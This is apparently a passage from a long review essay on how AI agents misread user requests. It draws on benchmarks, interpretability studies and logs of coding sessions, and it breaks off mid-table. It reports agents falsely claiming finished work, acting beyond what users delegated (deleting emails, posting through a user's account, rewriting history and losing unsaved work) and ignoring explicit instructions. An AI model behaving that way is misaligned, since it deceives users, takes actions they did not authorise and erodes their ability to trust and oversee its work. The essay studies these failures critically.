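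Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicting edits to the same lines but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do, such as which values to use. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same kind of error, in which one agent asks for a meeting at 2 PM and another replies "Confirmed", but they are in different time zones.

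Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it finished, but the merged code didn't contain it. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) includes an exchange in which one agent warns that adding its section to the other's branch will create a conflict, and the other replies that it will add the complete section. Hao Zhu, one of the study's lead researchers, had expected agents that could speak English to coordinate better, but their fluency often hid the failures.

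These cases show that an agent can state a correct plan, such as "I'll use numbered pages", and then wrongly report that it has carried it out. This affects how much a user can rely on what an agent says. The figures cover only failed attempts, so they don't measure how often agents do what they say they will overall.

The comparison with a single agent is somewhat unfair, because that agent could read both assignments and see all the code. Human pairs in separate rooms would lose something too, and no human pairs attempted these tasks. Even so, the result counts against the idea that similar training supplies common ground. The agents had plenty of one of the three kinds of evidence that Clark and Marshall described, a shared community. But they had no shared surroundings, and they made poor use of what they had already told each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly with its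 copy in the word game when at least one player knew the other's profession, but in that game the prompt stated who knew what, and nothing changed during play. In a programming task, each agent has to keep updating its picture of the other's work, and an agent working for a developer has to do the same with the developer.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, because its answers can't show whether it missed a fact or registered it and didn't use it. They often train a probe, a simple program meant to predict one property from the activations.

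In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read the activations of a version of Meta's Llama 2 during a conversation. The probes could estimate the user's age, gender, education and social class, though nobody had asked the model about any of them. Because a probe may find information that the model never uses, the researchers also shifted the activations, for instance towards a more educated user, and the replies changed. The experiment shows that a model can form a rough picture of the kind of person it is talking to, but it did not test whether the model can tell something as specific as what that person wants from a particular list on a website.

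In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama 3 answers questions about characters' beliefs. In their short stories, two characters each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The researchers copied the model's activations from one story into another and observed how its answers changed. The model appears to label each character, object and content by order of appearance, then look up the matching labels to answer a question. If the story says that one character watched the other, the model also retrieves what the observed character did and adds it to the observer's beliefs. This is good evidence against the view that such answers come only from surface cues, at least in stories this simple. But the stories state who saw what, whereas users seldom tell an agent what they have and haven't noticed.

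The most direct evidence on models' failure to ask comes from a 2025 study of ambiguous questions by Zhang, Duan and colleagues. It found that a handful of a model's internal units, sometimes only one, were enough to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, even though models often answer both with equal confidence. When the researchers changed the activity of these units, the model switched from answering to declining to answer. The models had therefore registered the ambiguity, and the signal could change their behavior, but in normal use it didn't stop them from answering. The experiments used short factual questions, and declining to answer is different from asking what the user meant. If a coding agent has a similar signal when it reads "add pagination", better detection of ambiguity would do little for the developer, because the agent already detects the ambiguity but doesn't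 act on it.

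## Controlled tests of agents given incomplete requests

Researchers test whether an agent at work would look for a missing fact, ask for it, or use it once it arrived, which two-sentence stories and word games can't show. They take a task with a known right answer, remove or scatter part of the request, and usually give the missing part to a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who made the request. They then compare the result with the same agent's result when it gets the whole request at the start.

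### One problem from start to score

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 requests into pieces. One request was a school arithmetic problem about how long it takes Jay to get to 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

The split version starts with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other four pieces are that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. If the tested model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the user will probably reveal next that he wants 60.

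After each reply, the test software checks whether the model has given an answer. If so, it extracts the number and compares it with 5. A right answer scores 100 and ends the conversation. A wrong answer has no penalty, and the conversation continues until the pieces run out. A model that is told the rate and the target first might answer 3 hours. It still scores 100 if it changes its answer to 5 when it is told about the melting, but it scores 0 if it never answers 5.

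By the last message, the simulated user has revealed every piece of the original problem, whether or not the model asked for it, so missing information can't explain a wrong final answer.

### Holding on to an early answer

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations about code, databases, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. When the request came in pieces over several messages, every model did worse on every kind of task, and performance fell by an average of 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on arithmetic fell from 90% to 64%. When the models got the same pieces in a single bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the requests explains little of the drop.

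To separate ability from reliability, the researchers ran each request ten times. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the request reduced ability by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%.

These measures exaggerate the contrast between loss of ability and loss of reliability. Four of the six kinds of task allow only a score of 0 or 100. With ten runs, about two successes are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100, and about two failures are enough to put the 10th percentile at 0. If a model went from ten successes to five, its measured ability would stay the same while its measured reliability fell by the largest possible amount. Still, the figures show that the models often failed at problems they could solve on another attempt.

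A possible reason, based on the conversations, is that models tended to answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that answer even when new information contradicted it. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

In a further test on four of the tasks, the simulated user restated every piece in a final message. GPT-4o scored 59% without this reminder, 77% with it, and 91% when it got the bulleted list with no earlier conversation. The reminder and the list held the same information, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points.

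Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested more directly whether a model's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average. In a smaller sample, the gain was the same whether the replacement text was short or as long as the original, so it didn't come from shortening the conversation. The average gain is small, partly because the replacement also removes any useful work in the earlier replies.

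Li and colleagues then chose 237 conversations in which splitting the request had clearly hurt the result, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. That figure probably overstates the harm done by single replies, because each conversation got about six new attempts and some may have succeeded by luck.

The problem is smaller in newer models but hasn't gone away. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on later models and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% before. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Li and colleagues still found losses in models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and a model's score on complete requests didn't predict how well it did on split ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*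 (2026) found that letting models search documents improved their answers but didn't eliminate the drop.

Two of the four failures occur in these conversations. The model guesses wrongly when it could have waited or asked, and then fails to act on the correction. A coding agent that did the same might build infinite scroll, be told that the developer wanted numbered pages, and add page numbers to the infinite scroll instead of starting again.

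### Missing details and unasked questions

In other tests, an agent gets the missing information only if it asks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix has to pass. GPT-4o shortened the reports, removing much of the detail. Agents then worked with the full report, with the short report and no chance to ask, or with the short report and a simulated user who had the full report. In the last condition, the instructions required the agents to ask questions.

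All six models fixed more problems when they could ask questions, with improvements of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The stronger models therefore did worse on incomplete reports mostly because they lacked information that a few questions could supply.

A second experiment tested whether agents could tell when they needed to ask questions. Each agent received the full or the short report at random and could choose whether to ask any. The neutral instructions said it could ask if something was unclear, and the strongest said questions were critical to success.

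| Model | Missed questions, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Missed questions, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Missed" is the share of short reports about which the agent asked nothing, and "needless" is the share of full reports about which it asked something. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often about short reports but no more often about full ones. Llama asked about nearly every report under strong encouragement and Qwen asked about none, so neither was responding to what the report left out. The experiment counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, which penalises an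 agent that sensibly reads the code before asking.

Reading the code before asking questions seems to help. When instructed to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four per problem and Qwen about six, but they got similar amounts of information from the answers. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Qwen sometimes asked which file to change, got the answer, and then searched for the file anyway.

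King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, used the same 500 problems but replaced each report with a short opening message from a simulated user. They note that real reports are often this vague. The 500 problems come from a larger collection in which reviewers judged 76% of the reports at least somewhat underspecified and 39% too vague to show what a successful solution would look like.

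Agents in a standard setup rarely asked for information. GPT-5 solved 47.5% of the problems and GPT-5-mini 34.3%. When King and Flanigan instructed the agents to list the details they needed, mark the unknown ones and ask about them, GPT-5 solved 58.0% and GPT-5-mini 58.8%. The smaller model had evidently failed many problems because it didn't ask for details, not because it couldn't write the code. On a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 68% to 40% when the simulated user stopped replying after the first message, so the user's answers mattered as well as the agent's planning.

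Asking questions can also go wrong. In one conversation about a simple fix, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, many of them unnecessary, and the simulated user answered only two. One unanswered question was what the program should do with invalid input. GPT-5 didn't ask again and had the program ignore such input, but the user wanted an error message.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of leaving out different kinds of information. It used seven versions of each of 48 adapted computer tasks. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, ran each version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage an agent's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

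When the goal was unclear or missing, agents' task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with the full request. Unclear context made them use more text without improving the result. When constraints were unclear or missing, agents completed almost as many tasks as with the full request, but the share of runs that kept within the constraints fell by 73 percentage points, which a user who looked only at the finished work might not notice.

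Some versions left out a rule entirely and still counted it as broken, so not every violation in that last figure is the agent's fault. But the result does show a limit of asking questions. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had then performed as well as it did with the full request, much of the unfinished work would have been recovered, but most of the broken constraints would have remained. An agent told to process a file can tell that it doesn't know what to produce, but it may see no reason to ask whether it should stay out of a certain folder.

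Agents can also learn little even when they ask about the right subject. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated traveller who wants a direct flight doesn't say so, but mentions having a packed schedule and wanting less time in transit. The agent has to ask about flights, hotels and so on, interpret the hints, and choose from a list of options. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, chose options that met all the traveller's preferences only about 20% of the time, and none uncovered more than about 31% of the preferences by asking.

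When the agent could give only one answer for each part of the trip, Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered more of the traveller's preferences than GPT-4o but scored slightly lower. When the agent could suggest several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 because it made more guesses, even though it uncovered about half as many preferences as before. These models are more than a year old, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the comparison shows why a good result alone is weak evidence that an agent understood the user.

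### Guessing without looking

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks, mostly involving a simulated iPhone. Agents couldn't ask questions, but they could find the missing information by inspecting the phone's settings and other records.

In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, using one earbud each, and asks the agent to connect the colleague's AirPods. Once connected, each earbud would play only one channel of a stereo recording, and the phone's sound balance strongly favours the right. To pass, the agent also has to combine the two channels, centre the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing, because changing the channel setting pauses it.

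The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met about 73% of a task's requirements. Newer models weren't consistently better: GPT-5 scored 44.9%, but its successor GPT-5.1 scored only 20.5%. This counts against the prediction that misreadings become rarer as models improve, although a few closely related models aren't enough for a firm conclusion.

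The tasks behind the 48.3% score were made difficult on purpose, so it doesn't estimate how often agents meet unstated needs in ordinary use. During task creation, a program revised the tasks to make the models fail. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Agents would probably have scored much higher on typical phone requests.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied 156 attempts in which an agent met some requirements and missed others that it could have discovered. Some agents acted before checking the calendar or the current settings. Others switched on a main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed something without considering whether to change it back. Of the four failures, these are mostly wrong guesses, because the agents could have found the evidence. An agent can't work out a phone's sound balance by reasoning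 if it never opens the settings, and longer reasoning added only about 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The AirPods task also shows how hard it is to write down what a user would want. The balance control is among the accessibility settings, and someone who hears poorly in one ear might have moved it on purpose. An agent that left it alone, or asked about it, could serve that person better than one that passed the test.

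### Doing more than the user delegated

An agent can also complete a task correctly but take a step that the user never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived and deleted some of the emails. She loses nothing important, so a test that checked only for harm would miss the unauthorised step.

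Zhang and colleagues searched news reports, online forums, research papers and other public sources and collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what someone had delegated to it. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what would count as completing it, and the action that went too far. In one case, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted on the forum through the user's account. The researchers rebuilt the cases in a simulated environment where the agent could take either the proper route or the excessive action. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks.

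Most of the pressures were ordinary features of work, including these:

- The instruction states an outcome but doesn't say where to stop.
- A phrase has two reasonable meanings.
- An earlier instruction still appears to apply, although circumstances have changed.
- Two goals conflict, and the user hasn't said which matters more.
- Something urgent or similar lies next to the item the user asked about.
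- The proper route takes more steps than a shortcut.
- Someone without the authority to approve an extra action makes it sound reasonable.

Researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses at low and high reasoning effort. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which included tasks with planted malicious text. In 87 ordinary tasks that the researchers matched with malicious versions, the rate was 23.5%, ranging from 18.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28.7% for GLM 5.3. The results combine all the ordinary pressures, so they don't show which matter most.

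Every original case in Zhang and colleagues' test was one in which an agent had already exceeded its authority. The test shows that current models still make such mistakes in situations known to cause them, but it doesn't measure how often those situations arise. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them.

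Taking unauthorised actions was a separate problem from failing to finish. Agents completed 92% of the tasks, and 19.1% of the completed runs included an unauthorised action, almost the same as the overall rate. More reasoning did not change the overall rate either.

Several of the four failures can produce this overreach. An agent that misreads an ambiguous phrase has guessed wrongly, and if a short question would have settled the meaning, it has also failed to ask. An agent that knows the proper route but takes the shortcut has failed to act on what it understood. The scores don't distinguish these cases because they record what the agent did, not how it interpreted the instruction.

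Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, or more careful agents may both ask more and overstep less. Timing also weakens the case for asking as a safeguard. In 68% of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and consulted the user, it asked only after its first unauthorised action, when the user could no longer refuse that action.

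### What a simulated user leaves out

Simulated users are unusually good at answering questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user has the full report and replies to each question at once. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more cooperative than a real person. In the authorisation test, the simulated user is described as busy, but it is instructed to refuse every listed unauthorised action that the agent proposes, however the agent words the request. A real person who has already approved many requests that day might read the next one less carefully.

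King and Flanigan had people check their simulated user. In 97.5% of 120 conversations, it stayed faithful to the original report, pursued its goal and didn't claim abilities it lacked. This is good evidence that the simulated user follows its instructions, but a real developer might misremember the problem, answer a different question or stop replying.

These tests probably overstate how much an agent gains by asking, and they leave out most of the burden a question places on a person. A simulated user doesn't lose its train of thought when an agent interrupts, so a test that counts only successful tasks tends to favour agents that ask a lot. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a test that partly addresses this by penalising both needless questions and failures to seek help, but its designers still choose the size of the penalty. Only evidence from real users can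 show whether a question takes 2 minutes of someone's time or 10, and the decision to ask often depends on that difference.

In other ways, simulated conversations may be harder than real ones. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user could reveal only one small piece of the request at a time, whereas a person who noticed the model was confused might restate the whole problem. To test whether the number of pieces mattered, the researchers split 31 requests into two to eight pieces. Two models did worse even with two pieces, so the drop doesn't depend on splitting requests finely. The researchers expect real losses to be larger than the ones they measured, because their conversations always end with enough information and real ones may not.

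Another limitation is that designers remove facts they know the result depends on, so every incomplete request has a gap that matters. Most gaps in ordinary requests don't matter to the user, so an agent that asks about every gap could do well on a test with only incomplete requests but be exhausting to work with. Tests that also include complete requests, such as *Ambig-SWE*, partly catch this problem, but they can't show how often real requests have important gaps.

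The gaps may also differ from real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with naturally vague ones and found that the natural reports contained more error messages, code and other technical details. People often paste in the error and forget to say what they expected to happen. Agents may find such a report easier to investigate, since the error gives them somewhere to start.

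Nearly all these tests also assume that users have already decided what they want. The snowball problem has one answer, each software problem has a fixed set of tests, and the simulated traveller has a full list of preferences before the first message. The manager who asked about the Henderson account couldn't have supplied a list like that. Qian and colleagues describe people's goals as emerging during conversation, but in their test the agent only uncovers preferences set from the start.

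For someone like that manager, a quick draft can be more useful than a question because it gives them something to react to. Laban and Hayashi count early answers among the causes of failure, and in their test the early answer does seem to make the final one worse. But an early answer might help a person who hasn't decided find out what they want, as long as the agent will abandon it if needed.

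## What logs of real use show

Logs of real sessions record users' requests, with whatever gaps they left, and often what users typed when the result was wrong. The logs can therefore show how common misreadings are in ordinary work and how they compare with other failures.

The infinite scroll case comes from the most detailed study of this kind, in which Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 repositories, which store a project's code and its history. Most sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with an agent as files in the project. Its users had put those files in public repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions came from the first release of *SWE-chat*.

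### Finding the failures

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. For each failure, it described what the developer wanted and what the agent did instead, and quoted the supporting lines.

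This first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them unsound. Sometimes GPT-5.4 had flagged an agent for acting without permission when the developer hadn't minded. More often it had flagged an agent for something that couldn't be confirmed from the log, such as not editing a file when edits may have happened outside the chat. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked each candidate for eight such mistakes and kept 16,118 episodes.

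Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on average. When the researchers ran the second pass without its list of mistakes, it kept many more episodes, but 27 of the 30 extra episodes they examined were false.

GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with what went wrong, why, how much damage it did and who fixed it. This step was less reliable. On 100 episodes, its labels matched the experts' final ones 84% of the time for what went wrong, 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The two experts had agreed on only 65% of causes before discussing them, so the findings about causes are less certain than those about what went wrong.

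### Misread requests and broken instructions

The table gives the share of episodes with each kind of failure. The columns add up to more than 100% because 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| What went wrong | All sessions | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
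| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

In 44.10% of the misread requests, the developer had left an important choice open. One was the pagination request, in which a developer building a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent replied that it would add pagination and make the page scrollable, and then built infinite scroll. When the developer asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?", the agent answered that there was no need to.

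Infinite scroll is a sensible guess for a page of memes, and the agent had hinted at it before starting. Its reply was arguably worse than the guess, because the agent defended the feature to a developer who had just shown that they expected something else. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the developer had given clear evidence of a misunderstanding, and the agent didn't use that evidence to repair it.

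Of the overreach episodes, 39.29% were also labeled as misreading. In one of these, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides' format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

When agents misreported their own work, they typically claimed success too early. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but the developer then got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on how it is defined. Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions, whereas researchers at Transluce, cited in *SWE-chat*, found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions in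 that paper's dataset.

Broken constraints, the largest class, fit the argument about missing common ground least well. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers had required. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of these episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction. Broken constraints make up about 28% of all episodes, while misreadings of underspecified requests make up about 12%.

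When an agent asks for confirmation after a developer has written "don't ask for confirmation", a lack of shared background or detail doesn't readily explain the failure, because the developer has already told the agent what it needed to know. Of the four failures, this one comes closest to an agent understanding a request but not acting on it. The logs can't show whether the agent had registered the instruction, but a more detailed request probably wouldn't have helped in most of these cases.

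The 38.33% figure probably overstates how often agents break explicit instructions. People are more likely to complain when they have already said what they want, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their logs capture broken constraints more completely than small coding errors that developers fix themselves. GPT-5.4 also applied the label too broadly. In one example, an agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed a developer's user accounts, and its later plans would have deleted the accounts again. According to the description, the agent should have inferred after the first loss that it had to preserve the data. That criticism is fair, but the developer had not stated the constraint in advance.

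The label "failure to follow a clear instruction" also explains very little, because GPT-5.4 used it when it found no more specific reason, such as an ambiguous request or an earlier decision that the agent had not carried forward. It attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, but an instruction that an agent ignores 20 messages after receiving it could reasonably go in either category.

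### Damage and correction

In 90.50% of episodes, the failure led only to wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken program. Eleven episodes, or about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. GPT-5.4 was least accurate at judging severity, so the boundary between wasted effort and minor damage is uncertain.

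Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution that was visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The last figure is not a reliable measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an agent that notices and fixes an error before the developer complains usually produces no episode. Some problems in the other 90.67% of episodes may also have been fixed, since people often move on without saying that something now works.

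Failures also tended to recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing another, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Each kind of failure was more likely if the previous session had contained the same kind, and this was especially true of malformed commands. In one case, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a program for running typed commands, didn't accept. An agent that starts afresh each session could easily repeat this error, as one would expect from Chollet's account of intelligence. But some repetition would occur anyway, because some projects are difficult and some developers complain more readily than others.

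### Editors, command lines and changes over time

Developers using an agent in a code editor tend to work closely with it, while those on the command line more often hand over larger tasks. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean command-line agents cause less trouble for the same amount of work, since each message may cover more work.

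Misreadings made up a slightly smaller share of failures on the command line than in editors, even though command-line agents work alone for longer and have fewer chances to check what the user wants. Broken constraints made up almost half of command-line failures. Damaging episodes on the command line were also more likely to affect the wider project (31.03%, compared with 12.70% in editors) or external systems (7.82%, compared with 1.60%).

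The two groups differ in other ways, including which agents people used, for what tasks and when. The difference in broken constraints remained when Tang and colleagues compared only SpecStory sessions (44.75% on the command line and 32.26% in editors), so combining two datasets doesn't fully explain it.

Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. This may be partly because command-line sessions, which had a lower rate, made up a growing share of the total. Public complaints may not have followed the same course.

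Misread requests fell significantly as a share of all failures in the combined data. But their share rose slightly within editor sessions and within command-line sessions, though neither rise was statistically significant. The overall fall therefore seems to come from a change in the mix of sessions. Misreadings per message may still have declined, since failures as a whole became rarer.

Broken constraints were the only failure whose share rose significantly in both settings. The share of inaccurate reports rose significantly overall but not within either setting. The share of faulty code fell overall and in editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour correct code because it is easier to measure than whether an agent follows a developer's rules or reports honestly. This would fit the premise that training rewards finishing, but logs alone can't test it.

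### Pushback, interruptions and discarded code

The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is a user's message and the work that follows). In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

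The pushback figure includes reports of faulty code and users changing their minds, as in "on second thought, skip the tests", so it doesn't mean that agents misunderstood nearly half of all requests. Few users changed the overall goal of a session, though. The researchers found such a change in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of other sessions.

The labels add more uncertainty. A small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, labelled the messages and was instructed to lean towards "pushback" when a message contained words such as "undo" or "wrong". Its labels matched those of human experts on 79 of 100 test messages. If its error rate was similar across the full dataset and all the errors went in one direction, the true rate of pushback could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

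Users pushed back most often in work on the visual parts of applications (74% of prompts) and in a group of version-control tasks that came mainly from one repository. The figure for visual work fits the prediction that agents misread people most when a request depends on something visual. But visible faults are also easier to notice, and people may care more about how an application looks than about how its code is organized.

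Some of this pushback may be efficient. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so a developer could often see a wrong guess and correct it in less time than it would take to answer a question. This reasoning doesn't apply to the longest turns; one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

Claude Code has a mode in which it writes a plan and then asks to start work. The action that ends this mode made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last one in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Many developers evidently read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

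Developers kept 59.4% of the code that agents produced and deleted most of the rest before saving their work to the project's history. Deleted code is weak evidence of misunderstanding, because a developer may ask for an experiment or a temporary test and never intend to keep it. The share kept rose from 44.3% in the April release, but the number of repositories more than tripled between releases and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The increase may therefore come from different users and tools as well as better agents.

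### Autonomy and expertise

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people give Claude Code. According to gu-log's summary, *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Someone who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting, so a rise in interruptions may show only that people supervise agents differently, not that agents misread them more.

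The same study found that on the most complex tasks, as CFA UK reports, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, it asked for clarification less often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* calls the difference surprising. Some of it may arise because the *SWE-chat* data cover tasks of every difficulty and come from developers who chose to publish their sessions. *SWE-chat* also appears to count only questions that Claude Code asked through a dedicated tool, so it may miss those written at the end of an ordinary reply.

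Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Some decisions could be put in either group. A programmer may see the choice between numbered pages and infinite scroll as a detail of how to build the list, but to the person who wants the list it can be part of what to build.

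Users who knew more about their task's subject succeeded more often. The study counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People in other occupations succeeded almost as often as software engineers, so knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more than a background in coding.

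These results give some support to the view that agents do well when people tell them enough. But the model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precise the user's instructions were and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude the user. A session that went badly might therefore make its user look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, values and dates, but this doesn't remove that problem. An expert may also succeed by spotting and correcting a misreading, in which case the agent understood no better at first.

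### Friction in ordinary chats

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Their lab at Stanford analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The sample excludes Claude Code, so it mostly shows how people use a chatbot rather than an agent that works alone.

Friction appeared in 49.7% of the conversations. The definition was broad and covered anything that slowed a user's progress, including errors, misunderstandings, failed attempts and rounds of clarification. Even a useful clarifying question can count as friction, so a perfect assistant might not score zero.

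In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user left something out and the model then misinterpreted the request. The model alone was the source in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted, and the user alone in 19.4%, nearly always because the request was underspecified. Incomplete requests therefore contributed to the friction in about 61% of these conversations. In the coding logs, GPT-5.4 labeled an underspecified instruction as a cause in only 15.36% of episodes.

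People may well leave more out when they chat than when they program, but the two studies also used different methods. Tang and colleagues told their model to choose "cannot determine" rather than speculate, and it did so for 26.85% of episodes. Shao and colleagues asked for the main source of friction and gave "underspecified prompt" as their first example of a user's contribution to it, which may have encouraged that answer. The two figures can't both serve as a general estimate of how often incomplete requests cause trouble.

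Users put more effort into requests when more was at stake, as Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion predicts. Conversations about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts, averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences, and their wording was about 20% more specific on the researchers' scale. Across all conversations, though, most users began with broad goals and few details.

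When friction occurred, users tried to resolve it themselves in 78.7% of cases. The most common approach, in 49.7%, was a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying missing material. Another 22.3% reworded or resubmitted the request. The researchers also had a model judge whether the friction had led to progress:

| Response to friction | Result |
|---|---|
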